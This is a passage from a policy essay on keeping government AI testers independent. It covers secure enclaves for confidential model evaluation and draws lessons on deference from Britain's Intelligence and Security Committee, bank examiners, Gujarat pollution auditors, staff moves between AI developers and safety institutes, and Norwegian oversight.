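2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software that is running. The developer and the tester each compare it with the fingerprint they expect, and send nothing if the two differ.
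4. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the prompts, both encrypted. Each approves the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts use only functions that cannot send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

The company that owns the computer would need the chip manufacturer's help to break this protection. The method also depends on the chip's secrets not leaking and on the software having no serious flaws, and researchers have found weaknesses in earlier enclaves. Whoever starts the enclave can still switch it off, so a developer that started it could end the test, though it could not watch it.

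*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial in 2024 in which staff from the UK institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that.

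The trial therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, but not that either would trust the method with something valuable. The other side could also see the model's full design, which no developer would accept for a frontier model.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, into an enclave, where two organisations tested it with secret prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI, used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own set of prompts on harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

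The protection was weaker than the design allows. Google's model used some proprietary code that the testers could not inspect, and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report meant to prove what software was running. A tester who wanted protection from Google therefore had to trust Google for part of the proof. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to work on them.

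Model size is another obstacle. The trial used a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model. Encryption slows the computing by less than 5%, but most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review, which is a serious problem for a government tester with only a few days before a release.

Until enclaves can handle the largest models, testers of closed models will depend mainly on developers' promises, which they could get in writing. The CIA's board recommended that branches of government sharing a network sign terms covering who owns it, who monitors it and what happens after a suspected breach. An agreement between an institute and a developer could specify who may read the test traffic and how soon the developer must delete it, and could bar the developer from ever training on it.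 It could also require the developer to tell the institute before opening the logs for a security investigation. It is not publicly known whether the American or British agreements contain any such terms.

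## Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee and the pull of belonging to the inner circle

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee consists of nine parliamentarians who oversee MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ. Just as Senate investigators worked on computers supplied by the CIA, the committee relies on staff who work for the Cabinet Office, parts of which it also oversees. Members see secrets that almost no other legislator sees, and this privilege might lead them to think like the people they supervise.

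### Who picks the members and clears the reports

Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister nominates the committee's members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House of Parliament then appoints the members drawn from it. Ministers cannot serve. The prime minister can keep a troublesome candidate off the committee by not nominating them, but cannot choose the chair, whom the members elect.

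The committee may examine the three agencies' spending, administration, policy and operations. A memorandum of understanding with the prime minister extends its oversight to other bodies. The committee can look into a particular operation if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest, if the prime minister asks it to, or if the agencies volunteer the information.

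Agency heads must normally hand over what the committee requests. Under the act's first schedule, only a minister can refuse, either because the information is too sensitive to share on national security grounds or because a minister could properly withhold it from an ordinary select committee. The second ground leaves much more room for discretion.

The committee must send each report to the prime minister before publishing it, and must remove anything that the prime minister, after consulting the committee, considers harmful to the agencies' work. The agencies have already asked for cuts by then. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), an agency head who insists on a cut the committee has rejected must come and argue for it in person. Asterisks in the published report mark the cuts. By convention the committee asks the prime minister to reply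 within ten days, as it did with its report on Iran (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025), but the act sets no deadline.

The Cabinet Office has employed the committee's staff since 1994. This became a serious problem in 2013, when the committee began to oversee two Cabinet Office units, the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. Both sides agreed that the staff should move out. The UK AI institute is also part of a ministry, but that ministry does not build the models the institute tests.

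### Ellsberg's warning and two other explanations

In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, described how access to secret information changes people. In late 1968 he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and had held many high clearances. Henry Kissinger was about to receive his own as President Richard Nixon's incoming national security adviser. Ellsberg warned him that he would first feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about policy for years without this information. Within weeks, Ellsberg said, Kissinger would forget that he had ever lacked it and would think that people without it were fools.

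In time, Ellsberg went on, Kissinger would discover that the secret information was often wrong or incomplete. But by then he would have become "something like a moron", because he would find it hard to learn from anyone without clearances. He would keep wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew, and because he had to hide his knowledge from them, he would think mainly about what he wanted them to believe.

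Ellsberg published this account more than thirty years after the conversation, and he was talking about officials who make policy, not legislators who check it. He is also a counterexample, since reading secret documents helped turn him against the war in Vietnam. Still, his warning explains how an honest person with nothing to gain could come to identify with insiders. An AI tester who has used an unreleased model could dismiss critics in the same way, because they have not seen it.

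The American political scientist Loch Johnson, who worked on the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, sorted overseers into four roles in *Ostriches, Cheerleaders, Skeptics, and Guardians* (2008). Ostriches pay little attention to the agencies, cheerleaders support them uncritically, and skeptics distrust whatever they do. Guardians both support and criticise them, which Johnson considered the ideal. Overseers can change roles. Edward Boland, the first chair of the House intelligence committee, had security clearances and began as a supporter of the CIA, but he later wrote the laws that restricted its secret war in Nicaragua.

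Amy Zegart put more weight on incentives. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011) she argued that overseeing intelligence wins few votes, because no large local group benefits from the agencies and few interest groups follow their work. Members of Congress therefore have little reason to spend years mastering a technical subject they cannot discuss in public. Congress made this worse by limiting how long members could serve on the intelligence committees and by leaving much of the power over the agencies' budgets outside them. On this view, overseers might neglect the job even if they felt no loyalty to the agencies.

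### Clearing GCHQ in forty days

In June 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that GCHQ had read private communications through PRISM, an NSA programme that collected messages from American internet companies. The reports suggested that GCHQ had done this to get around British law. On 7 June Malcolm Rifkind, chair of the Intelligence and Security Committee, announced that the committee would soon receive a full report from GCHQ, according to the committee's *Statements*.

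Forty days later, the Intelligence and Security Committee published its *Statement on GCHQ's Alleged Interception of Communications under the US PRISM Programme* (2013), in which it called the allegation "unfounded" on the evidence it had seen. GCHQ had supplied lists of the warrants in force, the e-mail addresses and other identifiers it had asked about, and the people it had monitored through such arrangements who were British or thought to be in Britain. The committee chose some of the resulting intelligence reports to read, questioned GCHQ's director and spoke to the NSA. It found that a minister had already signed a warrant in every case where GCHQ had asked the Americans for information.

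This was a real check, and more than the American leaders had managed in their briefings on wiretapping. But GCHQ had compiled the lists, and the statement mentions no attempt to find missing cases and no evidence from anyone who doubted GCHQ's account. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2013) widened its work to include written submissions and some public hearings only in October. By then William Hague, the minister responsible for GCHQ, had welcomed the findings and announced in *Foreign Secretary responds to Intelligence and Security Committee statement on GCHQ* that the committee had "cleared" the agency.

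Liberty, Privacy International and other groups took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints against the agencies. On 6 February 2015 the tribunal's *Order* (2015) declared that the rules for obtaining such material from the United States had breached the right to privacy or to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. The rules were in breach because they were secret, as Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal* explained. It was the first complaint the tribunal had upheld against the agencies in fifteen years, according to Bernal's *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*.

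The ruling does not prove the committee wrong, because the committee had asked whether GCHQ got around British statutes, while the tribunal asked whether the public could know what the rules were. The tribunal also found that the arrangements had become lawful, because the government had disclosed enough about them during the case. Simonsen (2015) therefore called the ruling a hollow victory in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*.

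One sentence in the committee's statement nevertheless fits Ellsberg's warning closely. The members noted that some of the law was in general terms and that GCHQ had "rightly" added more detailed internal policies. Those policies were a safeguard to people who had read them, but nobody outside could, and the tribunal later found the arrangements unlawful for that reason. The committee may have overlooked the problem because its own members could read the policies.

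The committee kept working on the subject after calling the allegation "unfounded", which it didn't need to do if it only wanted to protect GCHQ. Its July statement promised to examine whether the law was adequate, and in March 2015 it recommended a new act setting out the agencies' intrusive powers clearly. Parliament passed one the following year.

### The detainee inquiry that ended early

In March 2017 a later chair, Dominic Grieve, defended GCHQ against the allegation that it had wiretapped Donald Trump for Barack Obama. He explained why British law made this inconceivable, noted the agency's strong feelings, and added, "I echo that sentiment". Fifteen months later he published the harshest findings about the agencies in the committee's history. An overseer's sympathy with an agency is therefore poor evidence that the overseer will be lenient.

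Those findings appeared in *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition: 2001–2010* (2018), about the treatment of terrorism suspects after the September 2001 attacks. In 232 cases, British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected those services were mistreating a detainee. In 198 more, they received intelligence from a detainee who they knew or should have suspected had been mistreated. The committee found no policy of deliberately overlooking American abuse, but concluded that Britain had tolerated "inexcusable" actions.

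The committee wanted to question officers who had been involved at the time. Theresa May's government refused to make many of them available, and the committee decided it could not complete a credible inquiry without them. It ended the inquiry and published what it had found in the documents.

A deferential committee would more likely have interviewed the senior officials it was offered and issued a balanced final report. By stopping, the committee showed readers that the account was incomplete and who had made it so. Stopping also let the government avoid hard questions and face only a few days' bad publicity, because the committee could not compel the officers to attend. In 2026, an MP asked whether ministers would give the committee the power to summon witnesses and to punish agency staff who misled it. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, replied for the Cabinet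 Office that the 2013 act was designed to provide the access the committee needed.

AI testers could copy the committee by refusing to give a verdict when a developer gives them too little time or access. This would go further than the warning in the o1 report.

Grieve also responded to a rumour that the United States had censored the report. He said the committee had agreed to remove one word, in more than 300 pages, to meet an American security concern. He also complained that someone in government had abused early access to the text to brief the media and "draw the sting". The prime minister reviews the committee's reports to protect secrets, but this also gives the government time to prepare its defence.

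### Nine months to publish the Russia report

The committee sent its report on the threat from Russia to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019. While it awaited his clearance, Grieve protested in the House of Commons that the agencies had already approved the text. The government replied that such reviews often took weeks. Johnson had still not cleared the report when Parliament dissolved for an election on 6 November, and the committee ceased to exist. He cleared it in December, after winning the election, but only a new committee could publish it, and Parliament did not appoint one until July 2020.

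The government reportedly wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to lead the new committee. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won the chair with opposition votes, and his party expelled him from its parliamentary group. The committee published the report on 21 July, six days after his election.

The committee's report criticised the agencies as well as ministers. It described the defence of British democracy as a "hot potato" that no organisation wanted to own, and complained that MI5 had at first answered a request for evidence about the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union with six lines of text. The committee had finished this work before the delay began. The delay arose because the prime minister controlled when the report was published and who was nominated to the committee. Even a very stubborn committee would have faced the same constraints. Members' power to elect their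 own chair probably limited the damage.

### The dispute over staff, 2024 to 2026

In 2013 ministers and the committee agreed on a staff of 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut these to nine posts and £1.425 million. Over the same period the two Cabinet Office units that the committee oversees grew from about 150 staff in total to about 350. In 2022–23 the intelligence agencies' shared budget was roughly 2,700 times the committee's.

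The committee's complaint also concerned its staff, whom the Cabinet Office had promised to protect from influence by the officials they scrutinised. The committee wrote in its annual report that these promises "have been completely ignored" and that staff came under "exceptional pressure". It gave no examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials tried to change an inquiry's findings or argued over leave and office hours. In March 2024 the committee voted unanimously to set up an independent office linked to Parliament.

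Shortly before the 2024 election, the government agreed to 15 extra posts for the Intelligence and Security Committee, but officials did not act on the decision. On 1 May 2025 the committee's *Press Notice Covering the Work of the Committee* (2025) announced an "oversight crisis" and warned that without more staff the committee could not "keep its doors open". The notice gave reporters a Cabinet Office e-mail address for questions. Twelve days later, after more than four months of private requests by the new committee, officials confirmed the posts in writing. That July the committee met the prime minister, Keir Starmer, its first meeting with a prime minister since December 2014.

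By then the committee had asked for more staff, a separate office and a wider remit, and it has since made clear progress on staffing. On 20 April 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra money and staff. It was still reviewing the memorandum that lists the bodies the committee oversees, unchanged since 2013, and still discussing the "best operating model". The committee expects a separate office to require a change to the 2013 act. In the Commons in February, Lewis (2026, *Cabinet Office*) had raised the department's "dominant role".

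Parliament meanwhile gave the committee another job dealing with the same department. On 4 February 2026 the Commons demanded the government's papers about Lord Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, and the government agreed to refer to the committee passages it wanted to withhold on grounds of national security or international relations. After meeting Cabinet Office officials about this, the committee published its own account of events in its *Press Notice* (2026). On 5 November the department's permanent secretary, Little (2026), told the committee that police had released more of the papers and that some might need the same review.

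### Which explanation fits

Weak powers explain the end of the detainee inquiry and the delay to the Russia report, but they explain little about July 2013, when the committee's stronger legal powers had been in force for three weeks and GCHQ seems to have provided whatever the committee asked for. A shortage of staff fits that episode better, since a small office could hardly search GCHQ's systems for cases missing from the lists. It also fits the committee's slowness. An inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing began in May 2021 and was still open four years later.

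Zegart's argument about votes fits Britain less well. Three of the nine current members, including the chair, Lord Beamish, sit in the House of Lords and never face an election, yet Beamish has led the most vocal complaints. Still, having to stay silent can deter members from taking part. Theresa Villiers, an MP who often spoke about Iran, withdrew from the committee's Iran inquiry in 2023 because it would have limited what she could say in public.

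The committee's 2023 report on China is good evidence that its members had no general habit of discounting outsiders or deferring to people with clearances. The government described its approach to the committee as "robust" and "clear-eyed". Outside experts said the government had no effective strategy, and the committee largely sided with the experts.

It is weaker evidence about the agencies themselves. In its reports on China and Russia, the committee mostly accused the government of doing too little against hostile states, a criticism that many intelligence officers might welcome. It accused the agencies at length of going too far only in the detainee report. The committee also argues for its own budget partly by quoting agency heads, who say that its scrutiny gives them a "licence to operate". This argument treats public confidence in the agencies as something the committee produces,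 though it may be a shrewd way to ask a government for money.

Some members had belonged to the inner circle before they joined the committee. Rifkind had been foreign secretary, and so responsible for MI6 and GCHQ, and his colleagues in 2013 included Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. Their trust in GCHQ's internal policies may have come from years in government rather than from what they read on the committee. Four episodes that became public cannot separate the effects of earlier careers from those of serving on the committee, or show how often the committee deferred in private, as studies of bank examiners and auditors have tried to do for those professions. The two causes call for different remedies, because shorter terms would do little about habits that members bring with them. To address those habits, Parliament would have to take the power to nominate members away from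 the prime minister, or insist on more members who have never run a department that does secret work.

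## Bank examiners and auditors: measured evidence on deference

Britain's intelligence committee publicly clears or condemns an agency only every few years, so researchers have little to compare. Bank examiners and auditors make thousands of judgements a year, so researchers can measure how strict they are and have run an experiment on them. Bank examiners also have the legal access that AI testers lack. American examiners read a bank's documents, review its loans and question its managers on site (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013, *Inconsistent Regulators*). If they find serious faults, supervisors can remove the bank's senior managers, end its deposit insurance or order it to stop a practice. Despite this access and these powers, some examiners seem to have deferred to banks.

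### Beim's review of the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks, supervises some of the country's largest financial institutions. After the 2008 crisis, its president, William Dudley, wanted an outside view of how well it had supervised them. According to PBS, he gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access to investigate on the condition that the results remain secret.

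Beim interviewed dozens of employees and reported in 2009. *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a ProPublica investigation carried by PropertyCasualty360, says he concluded that the greatest obstacle to good supervision was the New York Fed's own culture, which had become too averse to risk and too deferential to banks. He found that examiners feared contradicting their bosses, who too often weakened their findings by forcing them into a consensus. Beim warned that this could lead to milder demands on the banks and to "a whittling down of issues or a smoothing of exam findings", as quoted in ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*.

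This kind of deference starts inside the overseer's office. An examiner who doesn't fear the bank, has no friends there and doesn't want to work for it may still soften a finding because a superior won't support it. The superior may be the only person who cares about good relations with the bank. Outsiders who read the final report could not tell who had weakened it.

Examiners also depend partly on a bank's goodwill, even with legal access to its documents. They can demand a document, but they may need the bank's staff to explain it or to tell them that a more revealing one exists. A cooperative bank can save an examiner weeks of work, so examiners have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

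Beim relied on interviews, and employees of a regulator that had just been through a crisis had reason to blame their superiors. But Dudley had commissioned the review himself and had little to gain from an unflattering result. The promise of secrecy may have encouraged staff to speak frankly, but it also kept outsiders from pressing the New York Fed to act on what they said.

Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up, and then encouraging them to do so. In 2010 Congress gave the Federal Reserve more authority over banks, and the New York Fed began placing specialists inside the banks that posed the greatest risk.

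### Carmen Segarra's recordings

One of these specialists was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, or helping banks follow the rules. She started examining Goldman Sachs in October 2011, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months, according to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*. She sued, claiming she lost her job for refusing to change a finding that Goldman had inadequate controls over conflicts of interest.

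In 2014 a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether she was right, because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under. Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), another copy of the ProPublica investigation, reports that a filing in the case disclosed her secret recordings of about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. She had wanted a record in case anyone disputed what happened. Senator Rockefeller had sealed a copy of his letter to Cheney for a similar reason.

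In one recording, Johnathon Kim of the New York Fed urged Segarra to concentrate on "consensus building" and acted out with her how she might win over colleagues. Beim had warned of the dangers of consensus almost three years earlier. The recordings also covered a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Banco Santander. Michael Silva, the senior Fed official stationed at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady", according to This American Life, the radio programme that reported the story with ProPublica. When Silva's team questioned Goldman's executives about the deal, he waited more than an hour to ask about the clause that interested him most.

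Neither recording proves much by itself. New employees in any large office hear advice about persuading colleagues, and a careful interviewer may leave the hardest question until late. It matters more that a high-level committee at the New York Fed overruled Segarra's finding. Dudley defended the decision at a Senate hearing, saying he understood that the senior supervisors disagreed with Segarra because they believed Goldman did have a policy on conflicts of interest. Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman* points out that he did not explain what evidence the committee had considered or whether it had looked at her documents. The senators did not call Segarra to testify, but they heard from Beim, who said the recordings "illustrated in Technicolor" the problems he had found.

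Dudley and Segarra could both have been right, since a bank can have a written policy and still control conflicts badly. Senior supervisors are also there to correct examiners who go too far. Dudley did not give the committee's reasons, so it is unclear whether they were correcting a mistake or protecting Goldman. After the recordings became public, Goldman banned employees from trading individual stocks in certain situations, according to ProPublica. That suggests its policy had room for improvement, though the bad publicity would have been reason enough to change it. The recordings come from one examiner who was in dispute with her employer, but they are more convincing because Beim had heard similar things from dozens of people before Segarra arrived.

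### Assigning auditors at random in Gujarat

Interviews and recordings cannot show what the same examiners would have written under different arrangements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how such arrangements affect what auditors report, using pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of only about 24,000 rupees, then roughly $480, for an audit. Taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not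 taking them all.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half the plants stayed under the old system. The researchers and the regulator put the rest under a new one, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept them.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
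3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, the engineers found that about 56% of readings were within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The 29-point difference consisted of plants that auditors had falsely passed. The new system cut this difference by 23 points, or about 80%. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

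The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles in smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old system fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who wanted to please a plant's owners without attracting attention would report a figure just low enough to pass.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. So the reform changed how firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones. This matters for the theory of capture because some psychologists have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. In Gujarat, better incentives greatly reduced the bias but did not end it.

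All the treated plants got the same package, which changed both how auditors were paid and how they were chosen, so Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each change contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Repeat measurements alone would do little if plants still hired their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment may also have helped by sending auditors to plants where they knew nobody. But limiting familiarity could not have been enough by itself, because auditors had filed false reports under the old three-year rule, which already limited it.

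### State and federal examiners at the same banks

Agarwal and colleagues studied bank supervision without running an experiment. American banks can choose between a state and a national charter, which gives them some choice of regulator. If one regulator gives better ratings than another, it may be more lenient or may have attracted safer banks. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both kinds of examiner therefore examine the same bank, on a schedule that does not depend on its health.

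Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly offset this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed, which suggests the federal examiners were not just being harsh.

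After ruling out banks' choice of regulator as the explanation, Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were softer where local unemployment was high, apparently because they cared about the local economy. State examiners were also softer where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. The study found no support for the theory that the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and the industry, made state examiners lenient.

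This is good evidence that job moves do not explain the gap between state and federal examiners. It is weaker evidence that job moves do no harm, because the comparison would miss any leniency that hopes of a banking job caused equally in both groups. One of the four researchers, David Lucca, worked at the New York Fed, and the findings were favorable to federal regulators, but the fixed schedule leaves little room for bias. The result does not contradict Beim, because the Federal Reserve's part of the scheme covered only banks with less than $10 billion in assets, far smaller than Goldman Sachs.

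The study also shows a drawback of rotation. Before the 1994 law, state and federal examiners both supervised these banks in every period. Once they alternated, supervision became significantly more lenient because the tougher examiner was no longer always there. Banks also tidied up their accounts somewhat as a federal examination approached. Under rotation, a new examiner may notice what the last one missed, but a lenient examiner can also undo a strict one's work.

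### Auditors who identify with their clients

Kwak considered shared identity the most important route to deference in banking, separate from payment, selection and local loyalty. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, measured it by asking 252 practising auditors about their clients. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept its preferred position. Experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their profession were less likely to do so.

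*Auditors' identification with their clients* (Svanberg and Öhman, 2015) reports a Swedish survey of 141 auditors outside the four largest firms. The results supported the same theory. *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics* reports another Swedish survey, in which 152 experienced audit partners described how they would negotiate with their largest client in a hypothetical dispute. The more they identified with the client, the more likely they were to say they would concede or compromise.

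These surveys directly measure how strongly auditors identify with their clients, but they cannot show that identification causes deference, because it was not randomly assigned. An auditor might identify with a client because it pays well, in which case money would explain both the sympathy and the concession, or because the client is usually right. The surveys also rely on auditors' own reports, which may differ from what they do when a large client is angry. Finally, a concession is deference only if the evidence supported the auditor's original view.

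Bamber and Iyer distinguish identifying with a client from being familiar with it, which auditors need to be to audit it well. An AI tester who knows a developer's models well may likewise find faults that a newcomer would miss. Moving testers between developers every few months would weaken any attachment, but it would also waste some of that knowledge. Bamber and Iyer's finding about professional identity suggests a remedy that would waste less of it, which is to give testers a strong profession of their own, with colleagues whose good opinion matters more to them than the developer's. Ellsberg's warning about people with clearances suggests that some of these colleagues should work outside the institute.

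### What carries over to government testers

Developers do not pay the American or British institute to test their models, so part of the Gujarat problem is absent, but they still choose who tests them. A plant in Gujarat risked closure if it failed to submit an audit, so it needed an auditor but could look for a lenient one. A developer can choose among government and private testers, and neither government can require it to use any of them. An institute that wants to test the next model may therefore gain from a reputation for being easy to work with.

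Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that examines a similar situation. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. A similar study of AI testing could check whether reports grow milder as a developer's next major release gets closer, though the institutes have probably published too few comparable reports.

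Repeat measurement would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an institute's tests on the same version of the model, without the first team knowing which ones. The American and British institutes could do this for each other if developers and the White House allowed it. A single mismatch would be weak evidence of deference, since the two institutes ranked o1 differently without any sign that either was deferring. The Gujarat scheme averaged an auditor's errors over many readings, and a check on testers would have to do the same. Testers rarely have time for this before a release, so the second team might have to finish afterwards on a stored copy of the model.

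The banking study suggests that testers may be more lenient with companies from their own country. State examiners were more lenient with banks when local jobs were at risk, and the US institute has to defend American technology against foreign regulation as well as test it. If the same thing happens in AI, British testing of American models would be a useful check on the American results. But Britain has its own interests, because Google DeepMind is based in London and ministers want investment from American developers. The finding about money and skilled staff also supports the worry that an institute with about 30 employees will have to accept too much without checking it.

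### Moves between developers and the institutes

Both institutes rely on people who used to work for developers. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, used to head OpenAI's governance team, according to AISI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026, had advised the government on AI and founded a technology company, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Paul Christiano of the US institute had worked at OpenAI and started the evaluation project that is now part of METR, according to the US Department of Commerce.

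Former employees know how developers build models and where to look for faults. They may also still have friends, or shares, at the companies they test. The surveys of auditors give no reason to assume that these testers will defer to old colleagues. Someone who left a developer to work on safety may identify more with safety researchers than with the developer, and so be harder for the developer to persuade.

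Pay makes it likely that some testers will go back to industry. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". They are probably hard to tempt with a job offer during that tour, but it ends, and the developers they have tested are among the few employers who need their skills. Raising salaries might keep them longer without making them stricter. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only where officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit.

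Published counts of job moves cover a wider group than the institutes' testers. The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, has listed more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who joined AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It counted 22 at OpenAI, the most at any AI firm. The officials came from the White House and other executive agencies, and many would have had to find new jobs when the administration changed. The count shows how much AI companies value government experience, but not whether any of the officials had been lenient.

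In Britain, two people behind the institute later took jobs with a developer it tests. Rishi Sunak, who launched it as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had not had access to government information for 14 months and would not advise on specific British policies. It still found a "reasonable concern" that the job could be seen to offer unfair access and influence. Matt Clifford, who built much of the taskforce that became the institute, joined Anthropic as director for international policy while he chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Figueiredo (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, that Anthropic said he would stay out of any matter involving the company. Within days he decided to give up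 the ARIA post. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* stressed that nobody had accused him of anything improper.

Neither man was testing models when he took the job, so these moves are weak evidence about the institute's reports. But they give Anthropic advisers with inside knowledge of the British government, and testers may notice where their former leaders have gone.

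The best-documented conflict-of-interest rules at the British institute apply to its chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic. An agreement published by the UK government and in force since June 2023 barred him from holding investments directly related to the institute's work. He agreed to sell his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Selling shares removes a financial interest in a company's success, but the seller may still have friends there or believe the company is better than its rivals.

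General rules for public employees address some of the same issues for ordinary staff. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. British civil servants may need approval to take a new job for up to two years after leaving. Neither rule is a general ban on testers joining developers whose models they have tested.

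A long compulsory break before such moves would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also discourage people from joining, when they already have to accept a large pay cut, and an institute without them would have to rely more on developers' explanations. The banking study suggests this risk is serious, because it linked leniency to a shortage of skilled staff and found no sign that the revolving door was to blame. A ban on working on a former employer's models for a year or two would do less harm, at least at the British institute, which has enough staff to assign someone else.

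## Norwegian and Dutch overseers with their own access and technical staff

Some bank examiners defer to banks even though the law lets the examiners see everything they ask for. Most intelligence overseers have less access, but those in Norway and the Netherlands can search the agencies' computer systems themselves, and they employ technologists to help them understand what they find. Norway's overseer is the EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian words for intelligence, surveillance and security. In the Netherlands, TIB reviews the most intrusive operations in advance, and CTIVD checks what the agencies then do.

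### Searching the services' systems in Norway

The Norwegian parliament elects the EOS Committee's seven members, who cannot be sitting legislators or former employees of the services. Five of the current members have political backgrounds, and the other two have legal and technological expertise. Membership takes about a fifth of a full-time job, so a permanent secretariat does much of the work. According to the committee's administrative report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the secretariat had 27 full-time employees at the end of 2025, in legal, technology and administrative departments. The number of technologists among them is unclear. The committee spent 52.3 million kroner that year, about $5 million.

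The EOS Committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026) reprints the law that gives the committee access. The committee may demand to see the government's archives, registers, premises and installations, and may inspect companies that help the services. Officials must produce material on request, and past and present employees must testify about their work. The committee decides what it needs to see, and its decision binds the service. An official who disagrees can only record a protest, which the committee must publish with its annual report. Anyone who obstructs the committee risks a fine or up to a year in prison. In Britain, by contrast, a minister can refuse the intelligence committee's request.

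The committee must carry out at least 13 inspections a year, and in 2025 it carried out 18. They follow a regular pattern:

1. The committee chooses themes according to where it thinks the risks are greatest, and tells the service when it is coming.
2. Officials brief the members, mostly on topics the committee has picked. The committee also asks them to report errors they have found themselves.
3. The committee searches the service's systems directly, without telling the service what it is searching for.
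4. It sends written questions about anything that worries it, and the head of the service may respond before the committee criticises the service.

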